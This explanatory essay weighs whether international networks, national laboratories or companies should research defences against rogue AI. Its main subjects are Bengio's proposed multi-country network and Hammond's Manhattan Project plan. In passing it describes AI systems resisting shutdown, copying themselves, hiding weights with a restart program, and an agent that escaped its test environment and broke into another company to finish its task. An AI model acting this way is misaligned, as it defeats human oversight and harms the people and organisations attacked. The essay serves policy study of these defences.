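# Who should research defences against dangerous AI: independent international bodies, national laboratories or companies

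## What countermeasure research is and who might do it

Countermeasures against dangerous AI are technical and organisational defences that detect, resist or contain a harmful AI system, or people using one, after prevention has failed. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, urged US senators to invest immediately in countermeasure research, alongside regulation and AI safety research (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). He wanted neutral laboratories in several countries to do the work. Governments and AI companies have since begun work on their own defences, so who should lead is a practical question.

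Bengio's main worry is rogue AI: a powerful AI system pursuing harmful goals, whether a person gave it those goals or its operators lost control of it. Bengio (2023) points out in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that staying switched on helps with almost any task, so even a system given an ordinary task could acquire self-preservation as a side goal. It would then resist attempts to shut it down, and might copy itself from machine to machine as a computer virus does. A hiring program that discriminates against women also does real harm, but it isn't rogue AI because the harm is a by-product rather than a goal.

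### How countermeasures differ from regulation and safety research

Regulation sets rules on who may build and use AI, and on what terms. For example, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants independent assessors to test powerful models and the state to have the power to block or reverse the release of any that the assessors judge too dangerous. Safety research tries to make a developer's own system behave as its makers intend.

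Countermeasures protect people when prevention has failed, whether because someone has built a dangerous AI system in a country with weak rules or because a company has cut corners under pressure from competitors. Bengio calls this a "Plan B". In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish efforts to influence which AI systems people build and how those systems spread from efforts to reduce the damage once a given capability is available. They expect the first kind to become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

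A small formula makes the division of labour clearer. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, estimates the chance of catastrophe as

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

A is the event that, within ten years, a midsize company can afford to build an AI that outperforms humans across a wide range of tasks. B is the event that someone then deliberately gives such a system a catastrophic aim. C is the event that someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, with goals that conflict with what people want. D is the event that existing defences hold. The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. Regulation and safety research mostly reduce that probability, while countermeasures raise P(D).

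With invented values of 0.5 for A, 0.2 each for B and C, and 0.5 for D, the product is 0.09. Raising D to 0.75 halves it to 0.045, as would halving the bracketed term. Nobody knows the real values, and Bengio suggests polling experts to estimate them.

The terms are also less separate than the formula implies. Bengio expects that people facing an attacker smarter than themselves will need defensive AI to help protect them, and he warns that such a system could itself go rogue. A careless countermeasure programme could therefore raise P(C) while trying to raise P(D), and avoiding this depends on safety research that is still unfinished.

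Support has grown since 2023 for the idea that prevention needs a backstop. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda that grew out of a meeting in May 2026. They gave "societal resilience" its own section, reasoning that growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

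### Four kinds of defence

**Finding and repairing software flaws.** An AI model can search a program's source code for errors that an intruder could exploit, write corrections, and test that they work without breaking the rest of the program. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. An attacker could use the same model to find the same flaws, so this research is dual use, meaning that its knowledge or tools serve both defence and attack. Each flaw stays dangerous until the software's owner installs the repair, so the paper lists faster patching among its priorities.

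The other difficulty is scale. Bengio notes that current defences are designed for a single piece of hostile code that a human has carefully written. But an AI-driven attack could launch a vast variety of programs at once.

**Detecting AI-run influence campaigns.** Bengio imagines armies of AI "trolls", each of which studies a target's online presence and then starts a conversation to shift that person's politics. A single message may look ordinary, so detection software compares many accounts for shared timing, wording or technical traces that point to a common operator. In his Senate testimony, Bengio also proposed requiring people to register for social media accounts in person, with identification, so that an AI system could not quickly take over large numbers of accounts. This requirement would be a regulation that also serves as a countermeasure.

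**Early warning and screening against engineered pathogens.** Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and refuse orders that match. For early warning, laboratories test samples from sources such as sewage or hospital patients for unusual genetic material, hoping to catch an outbreak while it is small. The testimony describes a scenario in which an AI system orders DNA over the internet and hires people, who may not realise what they are part of, to help assemble a lethal pathogen. Screening could stop that plan when the DNA is ordered, provided the customer cannot go to a supplier abroad that does not screen.

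**Finding and shutting down a system that runs without authorisation.** Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that a strong AI system runs across many computers, so it can't be stopped by unplugging one machine. The procedure in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) is to find the hardware running the system, for example by tracing its internet address, and switch that hardware off. This is fairly straightforward if the system has reached only a few data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, shutdown may not be feasible, and the remaining options to study include shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

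Switching off a system may not end the threat either. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containment, which stops the system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions. In his example, a system splits its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when the emergency seems to be over.

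A milder version of the problem has already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had left its test environment, reached the internet and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to complete its task, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Planning for worse cases is at an early stage. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

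### Why one government may not be enough

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise that its authors ran four times at RAND, an American research organisation. The players, who included current and former US officials, acted as the president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are coming in from around the world. A week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack, that nobody controls them, and that they have spread worldwide and begun taking control of factories.

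Even if Washington cleaned every infected machine on US soil, copies in other countries would keep running and could return over the network. The players judged that an effective response to a rogue AI would need rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. But if China had launched the attack, they would have treated it as an act of war, and they thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against Beijing while also seeking its close help. So they most wanted a quick way to establish who or what was responsible. Nobody played the Chinese side, so the exercises provide no evidence of whether Beijing would have agreed to cooperate.

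Gruetzemacher reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He wants automatic "circuit breakers", modelled on the rules that halt stock trading in a crash, inside individual facilities and at national level. He also wants a global layer, in which several jurisdictions would shut systems down simultaneously under procedures they had negotiated beforehand.

Countries can act together in a crisis without having done the research together. One country's laboratory could write the detection software and give it to the others. The others would have to be willing to run a foreign government's tool on their own networks, which is partly why it matters what kind of laboratory writes it.

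### Neutral, multi-country, non-military

Bengio asked for "neutral and autonomous entities that are ideally non-profit and non-governmental". His full proposal joins three properties that are easy to confuse.

A "neutral" laboratory chooses its projects and shares its results according to its mission, even when a sponsor would gain from a different choice. "Multi-country" refers to who governs the body and where its laboratories are. "Non-military" limits what anyone may do with the results, though less strictly than the term implies. Bengio would forbid the laboratories to use AI for military or economic dominance, but he expects them to work closely with member countries' national-security agencies when a defence is ready to deploy.

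An organisation can be neutral, multinational, civilian or non-profit without being all four. The International Committee of the Red Cross is committed to neutrality in war, but only Swiss citizens sit in its governing assembly. NATO has many member countries, but it is a military alliance and serves those members. A firm that sells spam filters to offices does civilian work, but it may operate in only one country and is run for the benefit of its shareholders. A non-profit also doesn't need a treaty to exist. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio announced his own non-profit, which puts safety research ahead of commercial aims.

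An argument for one property therefore does not by itself support the others. For example, someone might accept that several governments must share control of the research and still want their armed forces to use the results.

### Three candidate homes

An independent international body would belong to no single state or company. In Bengio's version, non-profit laboratories in several countries would rely mostly on public funding, and a multilateral umbrella organisation would coordinate them. He has also compared what he wants to a combination of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. The founders of such a body would have to agree on a charter and a budget, and arrange access to AI models, before much research could start.

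A national laboratory is one that a single government owns or directs. The US Department of Energy has several, including Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. Government AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are a newer form that test AI models and research their risks. Both depend on the national budget, and the government decides which results to share with other countries. Both also follow national priorities, which may be partly military. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI sector more resilient and also develop ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled military capabilities.

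For-profit developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and answer to investors. They own the models that a defender would most want to study and employ the people who understand those models best. Axios describes companies already experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the computing resources the agents need. Each company decides on business grounds how much to spend on threats from other developers' models.

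The work already involves both companies and government. Several large companies have voluntarily agreed to show US authorities new AI tools before release, DW reports. A bill before Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that is out of control, though the company would still have to carry out the order. The dispute is over who should lead the research and own its results.

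The most immediate disagreement is over whether an outside body could get enough access to the necessary resources to be useful, or would always be preparing for last year's threats. Work on defences needs strong models, a great deal of computing power and scarce specialists, and many players in the RAND exercises observed that AI talent is concentrated in the private sector.

Supporters of the three types of institution also fear different kinds of capture, in which an institution's decisions serve one government, company or other interest instead of its mission. Investors can pressure a company, and ministers can pressure a national laboratory. An international body may depend on one member for most of its funding. Part of the evidence on whether rules can protect institutions from such pressure is the history of earlier international organisations, which people interpret differently.

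Bengio wants to keep many defensive methods confidential, because an attacker who can read about a defence can design around it. But secret work is hard for outsiders to check, and somebody has to decide which countries to let in. Bengio would start with a group of democracies, whereas the players at RAND found they needed China. Bengio also acknowledges the objection that governments will not accept powerful AI assistants for their citizens if they cannot see how those assistants work.

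## The case for a network of independent laboratories in several countries

Bengio argues that some dangerous AI systems will appear despite regulation, and that stopping them may take AI at least as capable as the attacker's. Because AI that capable gives dangerous power to whoever holds it, Bengio proposes that several laboratories in different countries share the work, as an independent network with a single mission, the safe defence of humanity against rogue AI. Bengio outlined the argument in Senate testimony in July 2023 and set it out in full that September in an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*.

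### From leaky rules to several laboratories

The first step in the argument, that regulation may not prevent dangerous AI, is the easiest to defend. Bengio lists countries with weak rules, companies that cut corners, competing armies, criminals who ignore the rules and people who break them through carelessness. Regulators may also act too late or write the wrong rules, because nobody yet knows the best way to measure catastrophic risk.

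Events since 2023 have mostly supported him. In September 2026, 20 countries called for stronger oversight of AI during the UN General Assembly, while the United States was rejecting any push to regulate it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, so a gap in American rules matters more than a gap almost anywhere else.

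Bengio also argues that even the tiniest probability of a major catastrophe is unacceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out any laboratory that builds powerful defensive AI, because the laboratory itself has some small chance of causing a catastrophe. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a later essay by Bengio, makes the more careful argument that uncertainty about extreme risks calls for precaution. By that standard, the research is worth doing if it removes more risk than it adds.

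Experts disagree widely about how large the risk is. The Aspen Institute's *National and International Security in an AGI Context* (2024) cites a survey of nearly 3,000 published machine-learning researchers, in which between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey measures opinion, and nobody has a track record of forecasting such outcomes, but the results make the need for a backstop hard to dismiss.

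Bengio is more tentative about the second step, the need for defensive AI, which he says only "seems logical". Solving the technical problem of AI safety wouldn't remove that need, because knowing how to build a safe superintelligent AI does not stop somebody else from building a rogue one, as Bengio had already pointed out in his essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (May 2023).

Bengio's argument for special institutions assumes that defences need frontier-level AI, which is true of only some countermeasures. DNA screening can run on ordinary software, and registering social media users in person takes no AI. If measures like these were enough, much of his argument would no longer apply, because improving DNA screening doesn't give a team unusual power. The strength of the case for the network therefore depends on how much of the defence needs frontier-level AI, and nobody has worked that out.

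Third, Bengio expects superhuman AI to give whoever controls it, whether individuals, companies or governments, more power than anyone has had before. Regulation could make this worse. If licences and limits on open release allow only a few laboratories to work on the most dangerous systems, whoever runs those laboratories becomes very powerful. In his testimony he therefore asked that a substantial fraction of licensed organisations be obliged to spread the benefits, through public funding or public-good objectives.

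Carvalho (2025) raises a similar concern from economics in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He explores a scenario in which human-level AI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions, though he treats it as a tail risk (an unlikely but very bad outcome).

A smaller version of the problem already exists without superintelligence, because one government can cut off foreign users from a supplier under its authority. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts that the company disabled them for every customer within hours. A foreign hospital or power company that relied on those models for its cyber defence would have lost them the same day.

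Bengio also draws on machine learning, his own field, to argue for keeping such power away from dictators. A system trained by maximum likelihood uses only the explanation that best fits its data. A Bayesian system bases its decisions on every plausible explanation, weighted by probability. Bengio compares dictators to the first kind of system and democracies to the second. The analogy is appealing but thin evidence, since a parliament with a disciplined majority can also commit itself to one reading of events. Bengio also grants that dictators might act faster, which would be an advantage while a hostile program was spreading.

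The fourth step concerns the risk that a holder of powerful AI misuses it. If one country has the only advanced system and its democracy collapses, everyone is in danger. If several countries have comparable systems, the others can maintain a balance. Bengio also argues on scientific grounds that researchers make faster progress when several groups pursue different approaches and share their results. He points out that the first advances in deep learning came from just a few laboratories, and he told the senators that a single research centre would probably be less efficient than a network. However, deep learning's early experiments were cheap by today's standards. Five groups that each get a fifth of a frontier-scale budget might not be able to afford the necessary experiments.

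### How the laboratories would work

Each design choice is meant to remove a particular temptation. Bengio concedes that a for-profit laboratory could probably raise money faster, and from several competing sources. But its investors would expect growing revenue and market share, which would give it a reason to hide important discoveries from its rivals. If one of those discoveries were needed for a defence, everyone would depend on the company that hid it. An AI that can't act autonomously is safer, Bengio notes, but it has far fewer commercial uses, so a company under pressure from investors would tend to build the riskier kind.

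Non-profit status doesn't fully solve this. In a later opinion article, *For true AI governance*, Bengio acknowledged that investors had gained a great deal of influence at OpenAI despite its non-profit structure. The source of a laboratory's funding matters at least as much as its legal form, which is one reason he wants governments to provide most of the money.

A government that funds this research could use advances in AI to seek military superiority, gain an economic advantage over other countries, or suppress its political opponents at home. To guard against this, Bengio proposes that the laboratories be non-governmental, so that no minister could simply give them orders. He also proposes that democratic governments negotiate the funding together, with an agreement that rules out using the work to concentrate power. A defence minister who wanted a weapon from the programme would then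 have to persuade the other funders or break a public agreement with them. How well this would work depends heavily on the voting and funding rules, which Bengio leaves open.

Bengio would ban military and economic dominance as aims because they would start an arms race, in which each side has an incentive to put safety second. According to the testimony, auditors could check whether the laboratories follow safety rules set by the international community and the participating governments, and the laboratories' products would have to fit an agreed mission. Auditing would be difficult because a team has to attack its own defensive software to test it, and an attack that tests it well would also work as a weapon.

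National-security agencies would deploy the laboratories' finished defences. In a statement to a US government advisory committee (*NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*), Bengio (2023) added that the agencies can help researchers understand threats and vulnerabilities.

The same statement says the laboratories would be like academic ones, except that their research would be classified and shared only within the network. Bengio wants secrecy partly to stop attackers from designing around a defence and partly to keep the network's AI ahead of theirs. He expects people to build rogue AIs from the latest published research, so if the network makes a discovery that improves AI in general and keeps it secret, its defensive systems should be ahead of anything an attacker could build from that research.

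He allows exceptions for discoveries with safe uses in medicine or climate work, which would go to universities and companies, and for some safety methods, which would go to every country, including non-democratic ones. Somebody therefore has to decide which results are safe to release, and that will often be difficult. For example, a better method for predicting how proteins behave could help both a drug company and a bioweapons programme.

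The umbrella organisation would set the laboratories' governance rules and update their safety standards, and it might pool their computing power and part of their funding. It would also work with a globally representative body that sets safety standards for all countries, including those that don't take part in the research. Bengio suggests a link to an institution such as the United Nations, partly to keep a few rich countries from holding all the power at the expense of poorer ones.

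The inner circle could be small. In the advisory statement, Bengio suggested "maybe Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That choice fits badly with his argument about balance, because most of the group's computing power would probably be American. If American democracy failed, the other four countries would have nothing like comparable AI unless the umbrella organisation had already placed a good share of the machines outside the United States.

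### Testing the single-point-of-failure argument

In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio lists avoiding a single point of failure, one part whose failure brings down the whole arrangement, among the few things his plan depends on. He argues that if one laboratory produces a rogue AI, it will face several good AIs that are at least as capable, provided the laboratories have been sharing their progress.

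Some illustrative numbers help to test this. Suppose there are five laboratories, and each has a 10% chance of going badly wrong over some period. If their failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, then:

- the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one in 100,000;
- the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

So all five laboratories almost never fail together, but at least one fails about four times as often as a single laboratory would. In four out of five of those cases, the other four are still sound. Whether the network is better than a single laboratory depends on what those four can do.

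Real failures are unlikely to be independent. All five laboratories might use the same flawed training method or buy from the same chip supplier, or an intruder might steal every laboratory's passwords from one shared system. Suppose a fifth of each laboratory's risk comes from a cause common to all. There is then a 2% chance of an event that brings down all five together. To keep each laboratory's total risk at 10%, its separate risk when that event doesn't happen must be about 8.2%. The chance that all five fail is now

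0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082⁵ ≈ 0.02,

or about 2%, which is 2,000 times higher than before. The chance of at least one failure falls slightly, to 36%, because more of the failures happen together.

The table also allows for containment, on the assumption that a catastrophe happens if every laboratory fails, or if some fail and the others can't contain them. If there is only one laboratory, no other can contain it when it fails.

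| Arrangement (illustrative) | At least one fails | All fail | Catastrophe if the others contain half of failures | Catastrophe if the others contain nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Five laboratories, independent failures | 41% | 0.001% | 20% | 4% |
| Five laboratories, a fifth of the risk shared | 36% | 2% | 19% | 5% |

If the sound laboratories can contain a failure half the time, the network is about twice as dangerous as a single laboratory. It becomes safer only once they can contain a failure about 76% of the time. The shared cause barely changes this threshold, but it keeps the risk from going below 2% even with perfect containment.

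The comparison somewhat favours the network, because it uses the same 10% risk for the single laboratory as for each of the five. A single laboratory with all the money and all the best safety engineers might have a lower risk.

Sharing methods keeps the laboratories at a similar level, as Bengio wants, and should make containment more likely. But it also spreads mistakes. If all five adopt the same technique and it has a hidden flaw, they all have that flaw. A rogue AI inside one laboratory may also have access to everything the others have shared, including the defences they would use against it.

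Sharing may still be worth the loss of independence. If it raised the proportion of failures contained from 50% to 90%, but also made half of each laboratory's risk common to all, the chance of catastrophe would be about 7%. That compares with 20% for five laboratories that share nothing and contain half of failures, and 10% for one laboratory. A sensible compromise would be for the laboratories to share test results and warnings freely but build their systems separately. Bengio's request in the testimony for "independent and diverse research directions" supports this.

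The umbrella organisation needs to be set up with the same caution. Pooling computing saves money, but a data centre shared by all five laboratories would be a single point of failure. The umbrella organisation would be another if it could impose one method on all of them. Bengio warns more generally against putting all the laboratories under "a single strong-handed authority".

"Containment" also covers two different jobs. If a laboratory loses control of an AI, the others can try to detect its copies, block its network traffic and repair the machines it has entered. If a government seizes a laboratory on its territory, the others can only make sure that their own countries have comparable AI, and hope that this deters the government from using what it has taken. Bengio's argument about balance covers both cases, but we could infer little from a 76% success rate against a runaway program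 about the chance of restraining a state.

### Whether defence can keep pace with attack

The four sound laboratories could lose even if they are as capable as the one that fails, because an intruder needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to find and repair nearly all of them. The defender's disadvantage may be greater with a pathogen, which can spread from person to person while vaccine makers are still testing, manufacturing and delivering a vaccine.

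Causing a disaster may also take a less capable AI than preventing one. If so, there will be a period when attackers can act and defenders can't yet stop them, even if both sides progress at the same speed. Defenders might progress more slowly, though, because a laboratory that checks the safety of each new system before building the next will tend to fall behind people who skip the checks. The safety rules that lower a laboratory's own 10% could slow it down as a defender.

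In a discussion of *How Rogue AIs May Arise* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter placed the danger in a similar period, when well-behaved AIs already exist but are too weak or too badly coordinated to protect the whole world. The commenter argued that a sufficiently advanced and well-behaved AI would deal with the problem, so the challenge is to get through the time before one exists.

Bengio replies that defensive AIs should surpass rogue ones, not just match them, and that the network would gain this lead by keeping its discoveries secret. Secrecy works against an attacker who depends on published research. It doesn't work well against a model that is stolen or escapes from a leading company, because that model would contain the company's unpublished advances. To have a lead over such a model, the network would have to be ahead of the companies too, which is much harder than being ahead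 of published research.

A better reply is that defenders can prepare. They can start years before an attack and work openly with the owners of the systems they protect. They can repair software before anyone exploits it, persuade DNA suppliers to screen orders, and agree with other governments on how to shut down a data centre. A rogue AI has to hide, and it has to steal or earn its computing power. So defenders who only match its intelligence may still have more machines, more time and the law on their side. This argument is probably stronger for software, where an engineer can copy a repair to a million computers at almost no cost, than for biology, where protection often requires factories and clinics.

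If defence depends mostly on preparation, the number of countries that install the defences matters more than having the smartest AI. This supports Bengio's wish to involve many countries and keep close ties to national agencies. It gives less support to requiring each laboratory to build a frontier system, which is the most expensive and most dangerous part of his plan.

Bengio has since worked on a kind of AI that might make that part less dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and answers questions but does not pursue goals in the world. One proposed use is as a guardrail that would estimate the risk of harm from an AI agent's planned action and block the action if the risk was too high. A laboratory could use this to control its own agents and so reduce its chance of failure. But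 a terrorist group has no reason to install a guardrail on its own AI, so the approach does less against outside attackers.

It is also unclear whether safe defensive AI will be ready in time. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that when Bengio was asked whether researchers can solve alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) before AI becomes transformative, he answered, "I really don't know".

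The offence-defence problem applies equally to international laboratories, national laboratories and companies, since all would face the same unpatched computers and slow vaccine factories. But if attackers are likely to get a head start, speed matters more, and a network that has to negotiate a treaty before hiring anyone starts at a disadvantage.

### What Bengio has kept and changed

Bengio (2025) returned to the subject in December with *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*. His summary of the essay lists three categories of catastrophic risk: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. All three were in the 2023 essay, but the emphasis on managing transformative AI as a "global public good" is new. The summary does not mention laboratories or countermeasures, so it is unclear whether he still wants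 the 2023 network in its original form.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* defines a public good, in the economists' sense, as something available to everyone that one person can use without leaving less for others. A frontier model doesn't fit this definition well, because its owner can shut people out, as happened to Anthropic's foreign users. Safety fits better, and a 2024 statement by scientists meeting in Venice, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, applies the term to AI safety rather than to AI itself. Bengio's claim about advanced AI makes more sense as a demand about how the world should run it. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, he said in a 2025 talk that advanced AI must not be left solely to market forces or geopolitical rivalry.

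A classified laboratory can still produce a public good. National defence is a textbook public good because everyone shares the protection, even though armies keep their plans secret. The same could be true of the network if its defences protected non-members too. A repair to widely used software would protect them once the supplier released it, but a detection tool that only member governments could run would not.

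The larger change is in the *Blueprint* of November 2025, which Bengio co-wrote with Abecassis and colleagues. It too proposes that several countries pool their computing power, but to build frontier models able to compete with American and Chinese ones. The partners would be "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources. Abecassis and colleagues argue that these countries otherwise have to choose between depending on foreign AI and falling behind without it. They also see an unmet market for reliable AI in high-value industries. A month earlier, Bengio had made a similar case to Canadians, arguing that Canada must join with like-minded democracies to build and regulate AI or be dominated by the United States, China and their technology giants (Hemmadi, 2025).

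This would fix one weakness of the Five Eyes version, since the partners would have their own strong AI even if something went wrong in Washington. It could also give defenders frontier models, which they need according to the second step of the 2023 argument. But a partnership that sells to industry has to please customers and beat competitors, and Bengio ruled out for-profit laboratories in 2023 because of those pressures. Catching up with the leaders isn't the same as seeking economic dominance, and the two plans could coexist if the countermeasure laboratories had separate management and funding. A single organisation doing both jobs would have the conflict of interest he warned about.

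Bengio's most recent public appeals concentrate on prevention. In September 2026, he called for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, and a requirement that developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He also called for scientific independence from the companies and a shared way of reporting incidents. He did not mention the laboratory network. The following month, he and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

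We can't conclude much from the omission, because a short speech to the Security Council is a poor place to present a research programme. The speech also followed a summer in which AI agents had launched cyberattacks that nobody ordered, so rules for the companies were the obvious request. But he expected those rules, which were part of his 2023 plan, to fail in some cases.

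## The case for national laboratories and government institutes

Bengio's network does not exist yet, but some governments already own laboratories with guarded sites, supercomputers and scientists who hold security clearances. Supporters of national laboratories argue that giving these laboratories a new task is quicker than founding a new institution. Their favourite precedent is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs in about three years.

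### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

The best-known appeal to that precedent is *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), by the economist Samuel Hammond in Politico. He notes that the wartime project had 129,000 people at its peak, working on a problem that nobody was sure they could solve. He thinks AI needs research on that scale and wants the government to move with "a nimbleness not seen in generations" instead of waiting for the usual consultations.

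The project would bring the heads of the leading AI companies together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules. It would build government data centres with no connection to outside networks, so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet. It would compel companies to cooperate on safety research, and to train and test their riskiest models in those centres. It would also give outside scientists access to the inner workings of large models, and give the government a platform for training its own models, which Hammond sees partly as "a hedge against runaway corporate power".

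A week later, in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), he sorted AI research into tiers modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. Companies could freely do low-risk work in the green tier, which then covered almost every product on sale. They would have to disclose plans for orange work, such as models slightly more powerful than GPT-4, to the government, accept audits and keep the weights private. They could do red work, the most dangerous training runs, only inside the government's own data centres.

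Most of this is regulation or safety research, but the red tier could also help with countermeasures. Hammond wants the government to build models far more powerful than companies can yet justify paying for, including some it has reason to think are dangerous. Its scientists would then know what such models can do years before they reached the market. They would also deliberately train AIs to behave badly, to rehearse how one might fail. If this worked, it would reduce the attacker's head start, because defenders would already have practised against the next generation of threats.

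In 2023, a government could plausibly have afforded to take the lead in frontier AI training. Hammond put the cost of training GPT-4 at up to $200 million and the cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money, enough for 120 such runs. Frontier training has since become much more expensive, so the same sum would now give a government a shorter lead.

Hammond acknowledges that one of the government's runs might produce a superintelligent AI, and he would rather find that out under controlled conditions. But the project would then be a single point of failure. A government can partly guard against this by running rival laboratories. The United States founded Livermore in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos, and scientists at each have checked the other's bomb designs ever since. Two AI laboratories could catch each other's technical mistakes in the same way, though they would not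 protect against a president who wanted to misuse both.

The slogan also attracts people who want to build advanced AI first. Daniel Poneman (2024), a former US deputy energy secretary, observes in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* that a Manhattan Project could either advance AI or constrain it. In November 2024 a congressional commission proposed one to reach advanced AI before America's rivals. Energy Secretary Chris Wright later called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025). A laboratory founded to defend people against dangerous AI might receive orders to help win that race.

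### What a state has that others lack

Some of the knowledge that defenders need is secret. A tester can't judge a model's advice on building a nuclear bomb without knowing the correct answer, and US law restricts that information from the moment anyone produces it. Officials can share some of it with close allies under special agreements, but they could hardly share it with an international laboratory whose staff come from a dozen countries. Jill Hruby used to run the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy (DOE) that looks after American nuclear weapons. In the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, she called the department "unique among federal agencies" for how it combines science with national security.

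In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), Microsoft, which builds AI models itself, calls for compulsory government tests of the most advanced models before release, partly because governments hold expertise and sensitive data.

States are also better at preventing theft by other states. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights. A laboratory with a frontier-level defensive AI would be an obvious target. But government ownership alone doesn't make a site safe. The Department of Energy's budget request for 2027 reports growing potential threats at its ten science laboratories, partly because homes, schools and businesses now stand close to their boundaries.

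Only a state can force a company to cooperate. In September 2026, a coalition letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged the Senate to let the government, rather than companies, set binding safety standards. In July, Senator Mark Warner had proposed compulsory government testing of the most advanced models (Axios, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026).

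*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would also give the national laboratories a role. It circulated anonymously in Washington in November 2026, so it is hard to tell how much support it has. The plan would treat AI much as the United States treats nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them.

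Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as they already do at large banks, and would have full access to the models and facilities. The framework is mainly about prevention, but the examiners could also help defenders, because by watching a model during training they can learn, months before its release, what attackers may soon be able to do.

A state can also act without negotiating with other states. The order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users took effect within hours. But the parts of a government must still negotiate with one another. The Department of Energy (2024) helped form a taskforce on the national-security risks of AI that needed experts from six departments and agencies. Members of Congress disagree about which department should be in charge. One bill would have the Energy Department test and approve frontier models. According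 to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, that choice would probably draw scrutiny from civil-liberties advocates and industry. A rival draft relies on the Commerce Department.

Unlike company boards and international laboratories, elected governments answer directly to voters. Seventeen days after the November 2026 US elections, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described Senate Democrats debating how to pass AI rules quickly in the next Congress.

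Secrecy weakens this argument. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. A month later it still had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Voters can't judge tests they know nothing about. Hammond's plan has a similar weakness, because the consultations he wants to skip are one of the ways the public gets a say.

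### Three bodies at work

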